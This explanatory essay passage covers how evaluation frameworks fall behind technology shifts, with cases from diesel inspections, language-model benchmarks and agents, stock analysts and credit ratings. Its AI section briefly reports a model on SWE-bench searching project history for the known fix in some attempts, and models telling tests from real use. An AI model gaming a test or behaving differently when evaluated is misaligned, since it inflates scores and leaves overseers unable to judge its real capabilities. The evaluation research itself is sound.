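# How evaluation frameworks lag when the technology they assess changes

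## What an evaluation framework is and how a technology shift can make it misleading

An evaluation framework is what an assessor uses to judge something. It has four parts: a category, which identifies what is being judged; a measure; a threshold at which the verdict changes; and a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Vehicle inspectors, credit-rating agencies and laboratories that test artificial intelligence (AI) all use such frameworks. Stock analysts do too, and researchers call their habitual metrics and logic a schema.

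An evaluation framework suits the technology its designers knew. A technology shift is a change in how a technology works, or in how people use it, that breaks an assumption of the framework. Assessors can usually still apply the old measure after a shift and get numbers from it, but it is hard to know whether the numbers still mean what they did, which way they err if they don't, and what would lead anyone to revise them.

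### An everyday case: the diesel smoke test

Cars in the European Union undergo a periodic inspection that includes a test for dirty diesel engines. The category is diesel vehicles. The measure is how much light the exhaust smoke blocks, which an inspector finds by putting a probe in the tailpipe, revving the engine and shining a light through the exhaust. *Evaluation of Measurement Procedures for Solid Particle Number (SPN) Measurements* (Melas, Selleri and colleagues, 2022) gives the thresholds as an absorption coefficient of 1.5 per metre for cars built to the Euro 5 emission standard and 0.7 per metre for the later Euro 6. The threat model is that people breathe soot from engines that wear or neglect has made dirty.

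Smoke is a proxy measure here, an easily measured stand-in for the fine particles the assessor cares about. The proxy worked while engines that emitted many particles also smoked. Then manufacturers fitted filters that trap most of the soot. At idle, a diesel with a working filter typically emits fewer than 50,000 particles per cubic centimetre, and one with a broken or missing filter more than 5 million. Yet laboratory tests indicate that the second car's exhaust can still be clear enough to pass, according to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/688* (2023), which covers filters that are defective or that owners have tampered with.

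Melas and colleagues cite a comparison of 300 vehicles in which fewer than 1% failed the smoke test, while 15% would have failed a particle count with a limit of 250,000. A looser limit would narrow that gap, but the missed cars would still matter. In separate roadside checks on more than 300 diesels, the 5% that emitted over a million particles per cubic centimetre accounted for more than 90% of the sample's emissions.

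### How language models changed

Language-model AI has gone through several such shifts since 2020. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and the early ones did little else. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so given only a question, it might produce more questions. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models that evaluators adapted by putting three to eight or more solved examples before each test item. Often they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D instead of letting it write an answer.

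Chat models answer directly because developers train them further on instructions and on people's preferences among answers. ChatGPT brought them to the public in November 2022. Their answers were open-ended, so evaluators had no fixed answer key to mark against, and many began to use a second language model as the judge.

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning models use a lot of inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting, as distinct from training compute, which is used to make the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this extended reasoning with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Because these models reason at length, a test score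 now depends on how long the evaluator lets the model think.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in preview in February 2025, reads a programmer's files, edits them, runs the result and tries again. The software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called its scaffold, or harness. Developers have since combined agents into groups. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several others that search in parallel.

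These forms accumulate rather than replace each other, since an agent usually contains a reasoning model. By late 2026, frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, do much of their demanding work as agents, alone or in groups, and evaluators increasingly give them whole professional tasks instead of questions. Even those tests can fail to help a buyer choose a model. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, Lambert found that their headline scores differed only slightly and did not show which one to use.

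### Three ways to fall behind

Testing a model on its own may mislead people who use it in an agent, because the agent's behaviour depends on the whole system. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the other parts of the system contribute. The study gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. It varied five factors: the information the agent received, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, whether it had five, ten or twenty minutes, and which of three models it ran on. Testing every combination produced 432 configurations per task, each run five times. In 42% of the configurations, some runs finished and others didn't. The information the agent received affected results more than the time limit or the choice of model did, although the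 largest model had eleven times as many parameters as the smallest.

That last result is less surprising given that the most generous level of information was a full recipe for the task. All three models also came from one family, Qwen3.5, and the order of importance might differ with others. But an evaluator who reports one run as the ability of "the model" has clearly left out a good deal about elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, scaffold and settings used to bring out what a model can do. Time limits alone can change a score. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained between 6 and 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, when evaluators reran it and allowed three to five times as long.

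The problem is harder with groups of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for testing the group as a whole but acknowledges that this is difficult. Evaluators have to decide what counts as part of the system, the agents adapt to one another, and two runs that start identically can end differently.

A framework can also keep the right object and run out of scale. Saturation is the state of a test on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number for 60 benchmarks, as AI researchers call their standard tests. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap between them by its statistical uncertainty:

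R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Here n is the number of questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. The uncertainty is about 4 points, so R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high. If the fifth model had scored 82%, the index would be about 0.01.

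By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, but that count depends on the formula dividing by √n, where a textbook would divide by n. This keeps huge benchmarks from dominating the comparison by treating 10,000 questions as if they were 100. With the textbook version, the two-point gap above would give an index of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the textbook version, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though their ranking from least to most saturated barely changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

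The index can also be high when all the leading models do badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a technology shift can end it. A test that was too hard for every model of one generation may distinguish well between models of the next, once models reason at length or have tools.

The last way a framework can fall behind is that its categories stop fitting the technology. An electric car has no tailpipe, so neither a better smoke meter nor a stricter limit would help an inspector judge one. The Council of the EU's text for revising the inspection rules includes a recital stating that some of them are outdated because of rapid technological progress, and it names electric and hybrid vehicles. *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on 2 December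 2026 that adds checks on the components of such vehicles and on driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. Laws that sort AI models by training compute have a related problem, because inference compute now also adds to what a model can do.

### Errors in both directions

Old frameworks sometimes, but not always, make a new technology look weaker or safer than it is. Lambert gives an extreme case of underestimation from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small interactive environments. In one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-built one. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have concluded that the system could not do the task. The second score may overstate the system's ability, because a person who builds a scaffold for one environment may build part of the solution into it.

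Tools can also cause overestimation. In SWE-bench, a model must repair real bugs in open-source software, and the project's own tests are run on the result. A model that only writes text can't look up how the maintainers fixed the bug, but an agent with a command line can search the project's history for the later change that contains the fix. One open model did so in 24% of its attempts. Some of those attempts might have succeeded without the search, so it inflated the score by at most 24 percentage points.

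A single benchmark can both underestimate and overestimate what models can do. In SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, OpenAI found tests that rejected working repairs, which lowers scores. It also found signs that models had seen the same projects in training, which raises them. Akhtar and colleagues cite this as a case where scores plateaued because of flaws in the benchmark, not a limit of the models. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so evaluators could underestimate them and miss a dangerous capability before release.

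### Recalibration and reclassification

Assessors who notice a problem can recalibrate, which means keeping the measure and changing its numbers, or reclassify, which means replacing the measure or the category itself. Examples of recalibration are setting the smoke limit for Euro 6 cars at less than half the Euro 5 limit and adding harder questions to a saturated benchmark. Inspectors reclassify when they count particles instead of measuring smoke, and evaluators do so when they score an agent together with its scaffold instead of a model.

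Recalibration takes little effort and keeps old and new results on the same scale, but it helps only if the measure still tracks what matters. Several studies that Melas and colleagues review found that smoke readings do not do so for cars with filters, and some of them argue that the test can fail to detect that a filter is missing.

Reclassification took European inspectors about ten years. The Commission's guidelines on particle counting apply to light diesel vehicles first registered from January 2013, the generation that had to meet a limit on particle numbers when new. Germany announced in 2017 that it would add a particle count to inspections and started it on 1 July 2023, according to CITA's *Germany introduces PN measurement for Euro 6/VI diesel vehicles*. The Netherlands and Switzerland had begun that January, after Belgium, according to DieselNet's *PN-PTI testing starts in more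 European countries* (2023). The countries all counted particles but set different limits, which at idle ranged from 100,000 particles per cubic centimetre in Switzerland to a million in the Netherlands and Belgium. Germany also required three 30-second readings, while the Netherlands and Belgium required one 15-second reading.

The new measures in AI are also expensive. According to Lambert, a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000, and Wiedmann and colleagues found that a fair comparison needs about five runs of each configuration.

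Lawmakers can also leave the measure unspecified. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify which protocols. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider this sensible because detailed rules would soon be obsolete, but note that it makes the companies being assessed responsible for defining the evaluation.

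### Comparing the cases

Five questions make it possible to set very different frameworks side by side:

1. What did the framework assume about the technology?
2. What changed?
3. What did assessors who used the framework then conclude?
4. How long did revision take?
5. What else could explain the error?

The last question matters because bad results have many causes. When engineers first ran the model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for running language models, fewer than 20% of the model's attempts to use tools succeeded. After they fixed three bugs in vLLM, the same model succeeded 99.9% of the time. Someone looking for outdated frameworks could easily have blamed the test. El Filali and Bedar point out that an agent's failure may come from an ambiguous task or a broken scaffold rather than a lack of ability.

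The nine cases that follow, three from outside AI and six from within it, cannot show how often frameworks fail, because each was chosen for having involved a technology shift. Failures are also better documented than successes, since a collapsed rating leads to inquiries and papers, and people have little reason to write about a framework that keeps working through a shift. Akhtar and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate because they started with a list of benchmarks rather than a list of failures. They found that 31 of their 60 benchmarks fell short of high saturation. But they warn that their selection may lean towards widely adopted tests, and saturation is only one way a framework can fall behind.

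## Stock analysts facing digital photography and internet telephony

Sell-side analysts work for brokerage firms and assess companies' shares, as credit-rating agencies assess companies' debt. In their reports, analysts discuss a company's strategy, forecast its profits and share price, and recommend that investors buy, hold or sell. Their most important readers are fund managers, whose votes decide the annual rankings in *Institutional Investor* magazine, which affect analysts' pay.

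Fund managers value analysts' written reports and industry knowledge more than their recommendations. When the magazine asked its readers in 2003 to rank eight things that analysts provide, those two came top, while recommendations and earnings estimates came sixth and seventh, according to *Securities Analysts as Frame-Makers* (Beunza and Garud, 2005). Recommendations also cluster at the favourable end of the scale. In early 2025, 95% of the analysts covering Microsoft rated it positively, as did 95% of those covering Amazon, according to Sherwood News. Researchers who want to know how analysts judge a company therefore read the reports as well as the ratings.

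In *The Influence of Analysts on Innovation*, Benner and Beunza (2023) divide an analyst's framework into a category, a narrative and a schema. The category is the industry to which the analyst assigns the company. The narrative explains how the company's activities lead investors to value its shares, so it plays the role that a threat model plays in a safety test. The schema turns the narrative into measures and formulas.

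In the early 2000s, analysts put the large American telephone companies in the category "wireline telecommunications". They argued that millions of customers would keep paying for their lines while the companies held down spending and returned the money to shareholders. Their main measure was free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments. In 2003 Deutsche Bank's analysts expected Verizon to generate about $9 billion in free cash flow a year and called this the key reason to own the shares.

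Companies have good reason to fit the categories analysts use. Analysts may stop covering a company they find hard to classify, or advise investors to sell it, and a lower share price makes raising money more expensive. Analysts also hold on to their categories, and went on judging Pepsi as a drinks company when it owned Taco Bell, Pizza Hut and KFC. Benner argued in *The incumbent discount* (2007) that this is a particular problem for established companies when a radical new technology arrives, because the further they have to depart from their identity in the stock market, the more their share prices fall.

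### Film and copper wire

Mary Benner, a management researcher, studied the shift from film to digital cameras and the arrival of Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP), which sends phone calls as data over the internet instead of over a dedicated copper line. *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* (2008) found that analysts' reports on established companies largely left out both technologies, and that for several years neither seemed to have much influence on recommendations or share prices. *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change* (2010) then examined which of the companies' own strategies analysts noticed and liked.

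For photography, Benner read and coded 814 reports (8,166 pages) that analysts at five brokerages wrote about Kodak and Polaroid between 1990 and 2001. Both companies had brought out digital cameras and hybrid products that combined film with digital technology. Between 1990 and 1996, the analysts mentioned two of Kodak's hybrids, the Photo CD (38 times) and the APS camera system (144 times). They never mentioned the DCS 100, a new digital camera, according to INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), the journal publisher's account of the study.

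When analysts did discuss digital products, they were mostly critical. In 1994 a Prudential report predicted that shareholders would revolt once they saw how much Kodak was spending on "digital nonsense". Analysts who upgraded Kodak to "buy" or "strong buy" consistently cited the performance of film. Analysts began to acknowledge the importance of digital photography only in 2001, the year Polaroid declared bankruptcy.

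The telephone study covered 420 reports by Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank on four "Baby Bells", regional companies descended from the break-up of AT&T in 1984. It ran from 2002, when the start-up Vonage began selling internet telephony (VoIP), to 2005. The analysts ignored the companies' own VoIP-related products, such as Verizon's VoiceWing and Qwest's OneFlex, but referred nearly 800 times to their applications to sell long-distance service under Section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a service that would extend their existing business.

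INFORMS contrasts the analysts' silence about the DCS 100 with 493 press articles on Kodak's digital products over the same years. That comparison is uneven because it sets one camera against a whole product range, and five brokerages against an entire news database. Comparing the DCS 100 with Kodak's hybrids gives better evidence, because the same analysts mentioned the hybrids 182 times in the same period. But a count of mentions doesn't account for how much money each product could bring in, and an analyst with limited space might reasonably skip a product too small to affect profits.

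Doubts about Kodak's digital business outlasted the study. In September 2004 Kodak forecast that its digital sales would grow 36% a year between 2003 and 2007, up from its earlier forecast of 26%. Investors pushed the shares close to their highest price in a year, but CNN/Money (2004) checked six firms that covered Kodak and found that none had upgraded the stock.

### How ratings affect investment

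A bad rating for new technology would do little harm if companies ignored analysts. Benner and Ranganathan tested whether companies respond in *Offsetting Illegitimacy*, an early version of a 2012 article. They followed photography, telephone and newspaper companies from 2000 to 2007, when all three industries faced a digital substitute, and used food companies as a comparison. They related each company's average rating in one year to its capital spending in the next.

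Worse ratings preceded lower spending, and the effect was stronger in the three changing industries than in the rest of the sample. Companies that kept investing despite poor ratings were more likely to announce share buybacks. Benner and Ranganathan interpret the buybacks as a way to placate shareholders, since earlier research had found that announcing a buyback tends to raise the share price even if the company never carries it out.

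The study compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its revenue, earnings, cash and debt. This doesn't quite establish that ratings caused the cuts, because an analyst who sees demand weakening may downgrade a company shortly before its managers reduce spending for the same reason. Still, executives felt pressure from analysts. In October 2004, when an analyst asked Verizon's chief executive, Ivan Seidenberg, about the company's rising investment, he replied that "our Company cannot be afraid of you".

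### The same bundle from telephone and cable companies

VoIP also created something close to a natural experiment. It can carry calls over any internet connection, so cable television companies could now sell telephone service. Telephone companies responded by selling television, and soon both offered a "triple play" of telephone, television and internet. Analysts in two different industry categories were now judging similar strategies in the same market.

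Benner and Ranganathan (2013), in *Divergent Reactions to Convergent Strategies*, compared five telephone companies with four cable companies from 2001 to mid-2008. On a scale from 1 for "strong buy" to 5 for "sell", cable companies' ratings were better by 0.34 points on average. Analysts' reports also differed in tone. In September 2005 Morgan Stanley described the capabilities of FiOS, the fibre network Verizon was building to people's homes, as "second to none", but objected to its cost and wrote that a pull-back could improve the bank's view of the shares. The next month the bank wrote that faster investment would raise Comcast's spending in the short run but "should also generate stronger long-term growth".

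Benner and Ranganathan trace the gap to who owned the shares. Some investors want growth in future revenue, while others want dependable profits and dividends now. To measure the mix, they gave every mutual fund a score, m, from 1 for funds that hold mostly bonds to 5 for growth funds, with 3 for "value" funds that seek steady income. A company's investor profile is the average score of the funds that own it, weighted by the number of shares, s, that each fund holds:

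P = Σ(m × s) / Σs

If growth funds held 60% of a company's mutual-fund-owned shares and value funds held 40%, its profile, P, would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2. At the start, the cable companies' P was 0.77 higher than the telephone companies'. A one-unit rise in P was associated with an improvement in ratings of about one standard deviation, even after the study controlled for industry, financial performance and patents. Analysts also responded more favorably to increases in capital spending when growth investors owned the company.

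The gap narrowed over time as shareholders changed. Growth funds bought into telephone companies, income-seeking investors moved towards cable, and ratings followed. In February 2008 Deutsche Bank recommended buying Qwest. It explained that investors who wanted only a dividend had sold their shares after Qwest announced $200 million of spending on fibre, leaving managers freer to plan for the long term.

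Given this evidence, the analysts could have understood VoIP and still preferred the cable companies, so misunderstanding it may not have been their error. An analyst who warned Verizon's income-seeking shareholders that fibre would reduce cash flow was giving them true and useful information. Some of the gap may also have been unrelated to technology, because analysts tend to favour growth companies, which generate more trading for brokerages and make better clients for investment banks.

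Costs might explain the difference, but profits don't, since neither side's bundles made money at first. Verizon was laying new fibre to homes, while Morgan Stanley's analysts thought Comcast could extend VoIP to its whole existing network within two years. Benner and Ranganathan controlled for a company's total capital spending but could not break it down by purpose, so they could not compare what each company had to spend to reach a customer.

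### From cash flow to growth

In *Measuring up?* (2017), Benner and Ranganathan next studied how the analysts changed their minds, using analysts' reports and transcripts of telephone companies' earnings calls. They found that the schema shifted gradually from a logic of income to a logic of growth.

At first, analysts pressed companies to reverse any change that hurt the income measures. Deutsche Bank wrote in 2005 that if FiOS attracted too few customers, sceptics who thought Verizon should have cut investment sharply and paid out the cash would be vindicated. Analysts also kept counting access lines, the individual telephone connections on the old copper network. This count left out the television and internet service a fibre customer might buy, so it was a poor measure of the business Verizon was trying to build.

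Some companies gave in to analysts. Qwest had begun to respond to the new technology, but in August 2007 its chief executive, Richard Notebaert, assured analysts that it did not need to spend on a video network like Verizon's. In July 2009 Qwest reported quarterly free cash flow of $657 million, up from $460 million a year earlier, and attributed most of the improvement to lower investment.

The schema began to change when the old measures worsened. By then, managers had started to justify their investments with growth measures, which gave analysts another way to read the results. Then FiOS brought in revenue that analysts had not expected under the existing schema, and they became more willing to adopt new measures. *Curious and analytical* (2026) supports the idea that managers' language matters, finding that analysts become more curious and do more analytical work when executives focus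 on growth strategies.

Analysts eventually became more supportive of investments they had opposed and less supportive of the cost-cutting they had encouraged. Words about growth became more common in both reports and calls. Analysts even applied this growth logic to a company that was not pursuing growth, so they could now criticize a company for doing what they had asked.

Analysts' use of growth measures for a company that had made no investment like Verizon's suggests that they had changed the standard itself. If they had no fixed schema and were simply responding to Verizon's results as they came in, they should have become more positive about Verizon without changing how they judged the other company. The finding also means that a reclassification can go too far, with assessors applying the new measure to cases that the old one still fits.

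Analysts took about six years to revise their view of internet telephony, counting from Vonage's launch in 2002 to Deutsche Bank's recommendation of Qwest in 2008. They were only beginning to revise their view of digital photography in 2001, the last of the twelve years that Benner studied. Neither change has an exact date, because analysts don't announce a new schema the way a regulator announces a new limit.

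### Amazon as a bookseller and as an internet company

Analysts moved much faster with Amazon, which began selling books online in 1995 and went public in 1997. Beunza and Garud compared reports from between 1998 and 2000 by Henry Blodget, a prominent supporter of the company, with those of its critics. On 16 December 1998 Blodget, then at CIBC Oppenheimer, raised his target for Amazon's share price from $150 to $400. Hours later, Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch valued the shares at $50 and advised selling.

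Both analysts knew that Amazon had just received four times as many Thanksgiving orders as the year before, but they disagreed about what kind of company it was. The estimates below come from reports they had written that autumn.

| | Blodget | Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Internet company | Bookseller |
| Closest comparison | Dell, which sold computers directly to customers | Barnes & Noble |
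| Measure emphasised | Revenue growth | Current profits |
| Revenue expected in 2000 | $2.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Future operating margin | 12% | 10% |
| Value per share, 16 December 1998 | $400 | $50 |

The category affected the valuation through these estimates. Cohen saw little room for growth because selling books "is inherently a low-margin business", as he told CNBC that day, according to CBS News. Blodget thought Amazon's real business was helping customers work out what they wanted and delivering it, so he saw no reason for it to stop at books, music and videos. He reached $400 by averaging three calculations, which gave $380, $500 and $300.

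The estimates of revenue and margin don't fully explain the gap in value, though Beunza and Garud attribute all of it to them. Blodget's revenue estimate was about three times Cohen's and his margin was 1.2 times as high, so his expected profit was less than four times as large. But his value per share was eight times as large. The two must also have valued each dollar of revenue or profit differently, and comparison with Dell or Barnes & Noble can influence that too.

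Amazon's shares passed $400 within three weeks, and Blodget became the top-ranked internet analyst. *Institutional Investor* soon had a category called "Internet and New Media". But the rise in the price was weak evidence that Blodget had understood the company, because his forecast may have helped to cause it. Investors traded on his report, and more than ten times the usual value of shares changed hands that day.

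Blodget's framework was also hard to contradict at first. In May 1999 *Barron's* magazine attacked Amazon for announcing larger losses than expected. Blodget answered that the company was "investing" the money, not losing it, and that Amazon would be worth less if it cut back to show an early profit. He had forecast profits for 2001, so losses in 1999 could not prove him wrong.

In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, classified Amazon as an ordinary retailer and warned that it could run out of money within a year. The shares lost nearly 20% of their value, according to InternetNews' *Mary, Mary, Quite Contrary*. Other analysts were slower to react. Knowledge at Wharton reported that the shares had halved over three months, yet in the last week of June Amazon had exactly as many "strong buy", "buy" and "hold" ratings as before the fall, and no analyst recommended selling.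 On 26 July Amazon reported less revenue than Blodget had predicted, and six analysts downgraded it the next day.

Analysts still had not settled on a category for Amazon. Late in 2004 they were again starting to think it "may be just a retailer", as Knowledge at Wharton put it. Two years later they disliked its move into renting out computing power, now called Amazon Web Services, and the shares fell by 20%. By 2022 the founder, Jeff Bezos, could point to annual revenue of $62 billion from that business. Blodget had imagined Amazon adding toys, credit cards and food, but neither he nor Cohen had a category that would have led them to expect computing.

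Blodget may also have persisted because of conflicts of interest. He had moved to Merrill Lynch after his famous forecast, and he left in November 2001, after an investigation by New York's attorney general found emails in which he privately criticised companies that he recommended in public. Beunza and Garud reply that he wrote the emails after the period they studied, and about companies other than Amazon. They think his reputation also constrained him, since an analyst known for one view of a company loses credibility by changing it every month. Both motives may have influenced him, and the reports alone cannot show how much each mattered.

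### How frames form and become fixed

Analysts took years to develop a new schema for the telephone companies but had one for Amazon almost at once. Benner and Beunza's theory is that analysts create new evaluative frames mainly for young companies. An evaluative frame is their term for the combination of category, narrative and schema.

Analysts start looking for a new framework when the existing one cannot explain a company's share price. This is most likely when the company sells something new, its managers insist that it is unlike established businesses, and investors value it highly although it makes little or no profit. Tesla met all three conditions. In 2012 JP Morgan's analysts valued it with the usual methods for carmakers and struggled to justify the price. By 2017 analysts at Evercore had decided that Tesla was not a conventional car company and noted that the market did not value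 it as one. An analyst at another firm drove a Tesla for seven months before upgrading the shares.

Analysts can then use a new category directly in a valuation. In 2019 Wells Fargo's analysts forecast that Uber's American ride business would earn $3.9 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2028. They multiplied this by 15.7, the average for a group of mature consumer internet companies, to value the business at about $62 billion in 2028. If they had treated Uber as a transport company and used a different multiple, the same forecast would have produced a different valuation.

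Frames converge as analysts see which one predicts share prices best and adopt it. Profits speed this up because analysts can then use standard formulas that value a company by its expected income. The company also begins to act in line with the frame and to report its results in analysts' terms, which makes it still easier to predict. Eventually the frame becomes fixed, and analysts then reward small improvements to the existing business and penalise larger departures from it.

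Success can make a company harder to reclassify, because its current shareholders bought in based on the old frame and analysts have a record of accurate forecasts to protect. During the 1990s, analysts did not regard established companies that built websites as "internet companies," although they did regard start-ups doing similar things that way. Benner and Beunza expect change only if an established company can persist until the new business produces results that the old frame cannot explain, or if investors first push the share price above what that frame would predict. Some companies leave the stock market instead. Michael Dell took his computer company private in 2013 after investors and analysts reacted badly to its attempts to move beyond laptops and desktops.

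The theory also tries to reconcile conflicting findings. Benner and Beunza cite He and Tian (2013) as finding that analysts discourage innovation and Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats (2019) as finding that analysts encourage it. Benner and Beunza argue that both can be right, because new frames help young companies raise money for unfamiliar ideas and fixed frames hold older companies back. But they built this explanation from published cases such as Amazon, Kodak and Verizon, so those cases cannot also test it, and they leave testing to later research.

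### Whether the analysts were wrong

The most serious objection is that analysts may have judged the new businesses correctly. Their job is to value shares, and a technology can succeed while the established companies that adopt it make little money. According to an account from the University of Rochester, Kodak's managers were fully aware of digital photography and had plenty of patents, but electronic cameras offered less than 10% of the profit available from film, so every customer who switched would cost the company money.

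Kodak's history does not show whether analysts were right to be sceptical of digital photography. The company did go into digital cameras, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012 and announced the following month that it would stop making them. Analysts could have delayed the move until it was too late, or they could have been right to expect poor returns. However, Benner found that their optimism about Kodak's and Polaroid's film-based products was not generally associated with successful outcomes, so at the least they applied their scepticism unevenly.

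Verizon's fibre and Amazon's computing business are stronger evidence of error, because both brought in revenue that analysts had not expected. But revenue alone does not show a good return on the billions invested, and people remember these examples partly because the investments worked. Analysts also made the opposite error with Amazon in 1999, when they excused losses because of the new category that they would have counted against the company under the old one.

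Coding analysts' reports shows what they chose to write about and whether they approved at the time, without the hindsight that could affect later interviews. But it can't show what they knew and left out, or what they told clients by telephone. Another limitation is that the researchers already knew the outcome when they classified products as new technology or extensions of the old.

The analysts, companies and decades differed between photography and telephony, which gives some reason to think the pattern is not limited to one industry. But the new technology turned out to be a real threat in both cases, so an analyst who ignores new technologies will look wrong in this sample. To find out whether such an analyst is usually wrong, a researcher would have to compare what analysts wrote about technologies that seemed threatening at the time, including those that came to nothing.

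## Credit-rating agencies and structured finance

Credit-rating agencies use a more explicit framework to assess debt than a stock analyst's schema. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to pay what it owes. The three largest agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. S&P and Fitch grade by the probability of default, while Moody's grades by expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors would lose in a default. The top grade is AAA at S&P and Fitch and Aaa at Moody's.

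The safest credit grades differ little in default risk. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reproduces the ten-year default rates that Fitch derived from the history of corporate bonds. They are 0.19% for AAA, 0.89% for AA and 7.26% for BBB-, the lowest "investment grade". Ten grades fall within this range, so a small error in the estimated risk can move a bond by several grades.

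Until structured finance grew, the agencies mostly rated the debt of one company at a time. They had to estimate how likely each company was to default, but they could ignore whether many would default together.

### How a risky pool yields a safe security

In structured finance, a bank puts many loans or bonds into a pool and sells claims on the pool's income. The claims, known as tranches, are ranked by priority. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only once the tranches below it are worthless. The collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a common example.

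Issuers wanted the agencies to grade tranches on the corporate bond scale because many investors had rules that referred to those grades. An insurer that could not buy risky company loans could buy the AAA tranche of a pool of them. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from rating corporate bonds. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with fewer than 1% of corporate issues.

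Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10%, nothing. A bank pools them and sells two tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. The risk of the senior tranche therefore depends on the default correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the defaults are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If p is the probability that one bond defaults, the probability that both do is

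p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

Here p is 0.1, so the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The senior tranche's risk is 1% if the defaults are independent, 2.8% if the correlation is 0.2, and 10%, the same as a single bond's, if the bonds always default together.

Correlation among the bonds in a pool changes how the expected loss is divided between the tranches, but not the total. When correlation rises from 0 to 0.2, the junior tranche's risk falls from 19% to 17.2%, and the senior tranche's risk rises by the same 1.8 percentage points. An agency that underestimates correlation can therefore rate every bond in the pool correctly and still rate the senior tranche too highly.

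### Why repackaging magnifies the error

Banks also pooled tranches and divided them again. Suppose a bank combines two of the senior tranches above, from separate pools, and divides them in the same way. If the two tranches are as correlated with each other as the bonds are, the formula applies again, with the first result as the new p.

| Default correlation | Risk of the first senior tranche | Risk of the repackaged senior tranche |
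|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.62% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.2 understates the first tranche's risk by a factor of 2.8 and the repackaged tranche's by a factor of 62. The second error is larger because the analyst starts from a risk estimate that is already too low and then assumes independence again.

Coval and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger simulation. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds each, combined the middle-ranking, or "mezzanine", tranches into a new pool, and divided that pool into tranches. When they raised the correlation within each original pool from 0.2 to 0.4, the original mezzanine tranches fell three grades, from BBB- to BB-, while the new pool's mezzanine tranche fell thirteen, from AAA to B+.

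The top tranche of the repackaged pool kept its AAA grade in that test, but the simulation assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated, which is optimistic if all the pools contain mortgages. Repackaging also magnified other mistakes. If each bond's probability of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds fell only two grades, while the repackaged mezzanine tranche fell nine.

### The binomial expansion technique

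Moody's introduced its best-known method for rating CDOs, the binomial expansion technique, in 1996. The technique replaces the real pool with an imaginary one that contains fewer bonds, all with the same size and probability of default, and all defaulting independently. The number of imaginary bonds is called the diversity score. Analysts can then use the binomial formula to calculate the probability of each possible number of defaults, and work out each tranche's loss in each case.

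Gary Witt, who rated CDOs at Moody's from 2000 and was one of the group's managers from March 2004 to September 2005, described the technique to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. His example in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) is a pool of 100 corporate bonds, worth $100 million in total, each with a 5% probability of default. He assumes for simplicity that a bond that defaults pays nothing. The senior tranche is $70 million, so it fails only if losses exceed $30 million.

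| Diversity score | Defaults needed for the senior tranche to fail | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 2.3% |

Witt would grade the tranche Aaa with a score of 20 and about Aa2 with a score of 10. A score of 5, which he does not consider, would put it far below either. The grade thus depends heavily on the diversity score, and the diversity score depends on what Moody's assumed about correlation. For n similar bonds that all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the version of the score that Moody's adopted in 2000 simplifies to

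D = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

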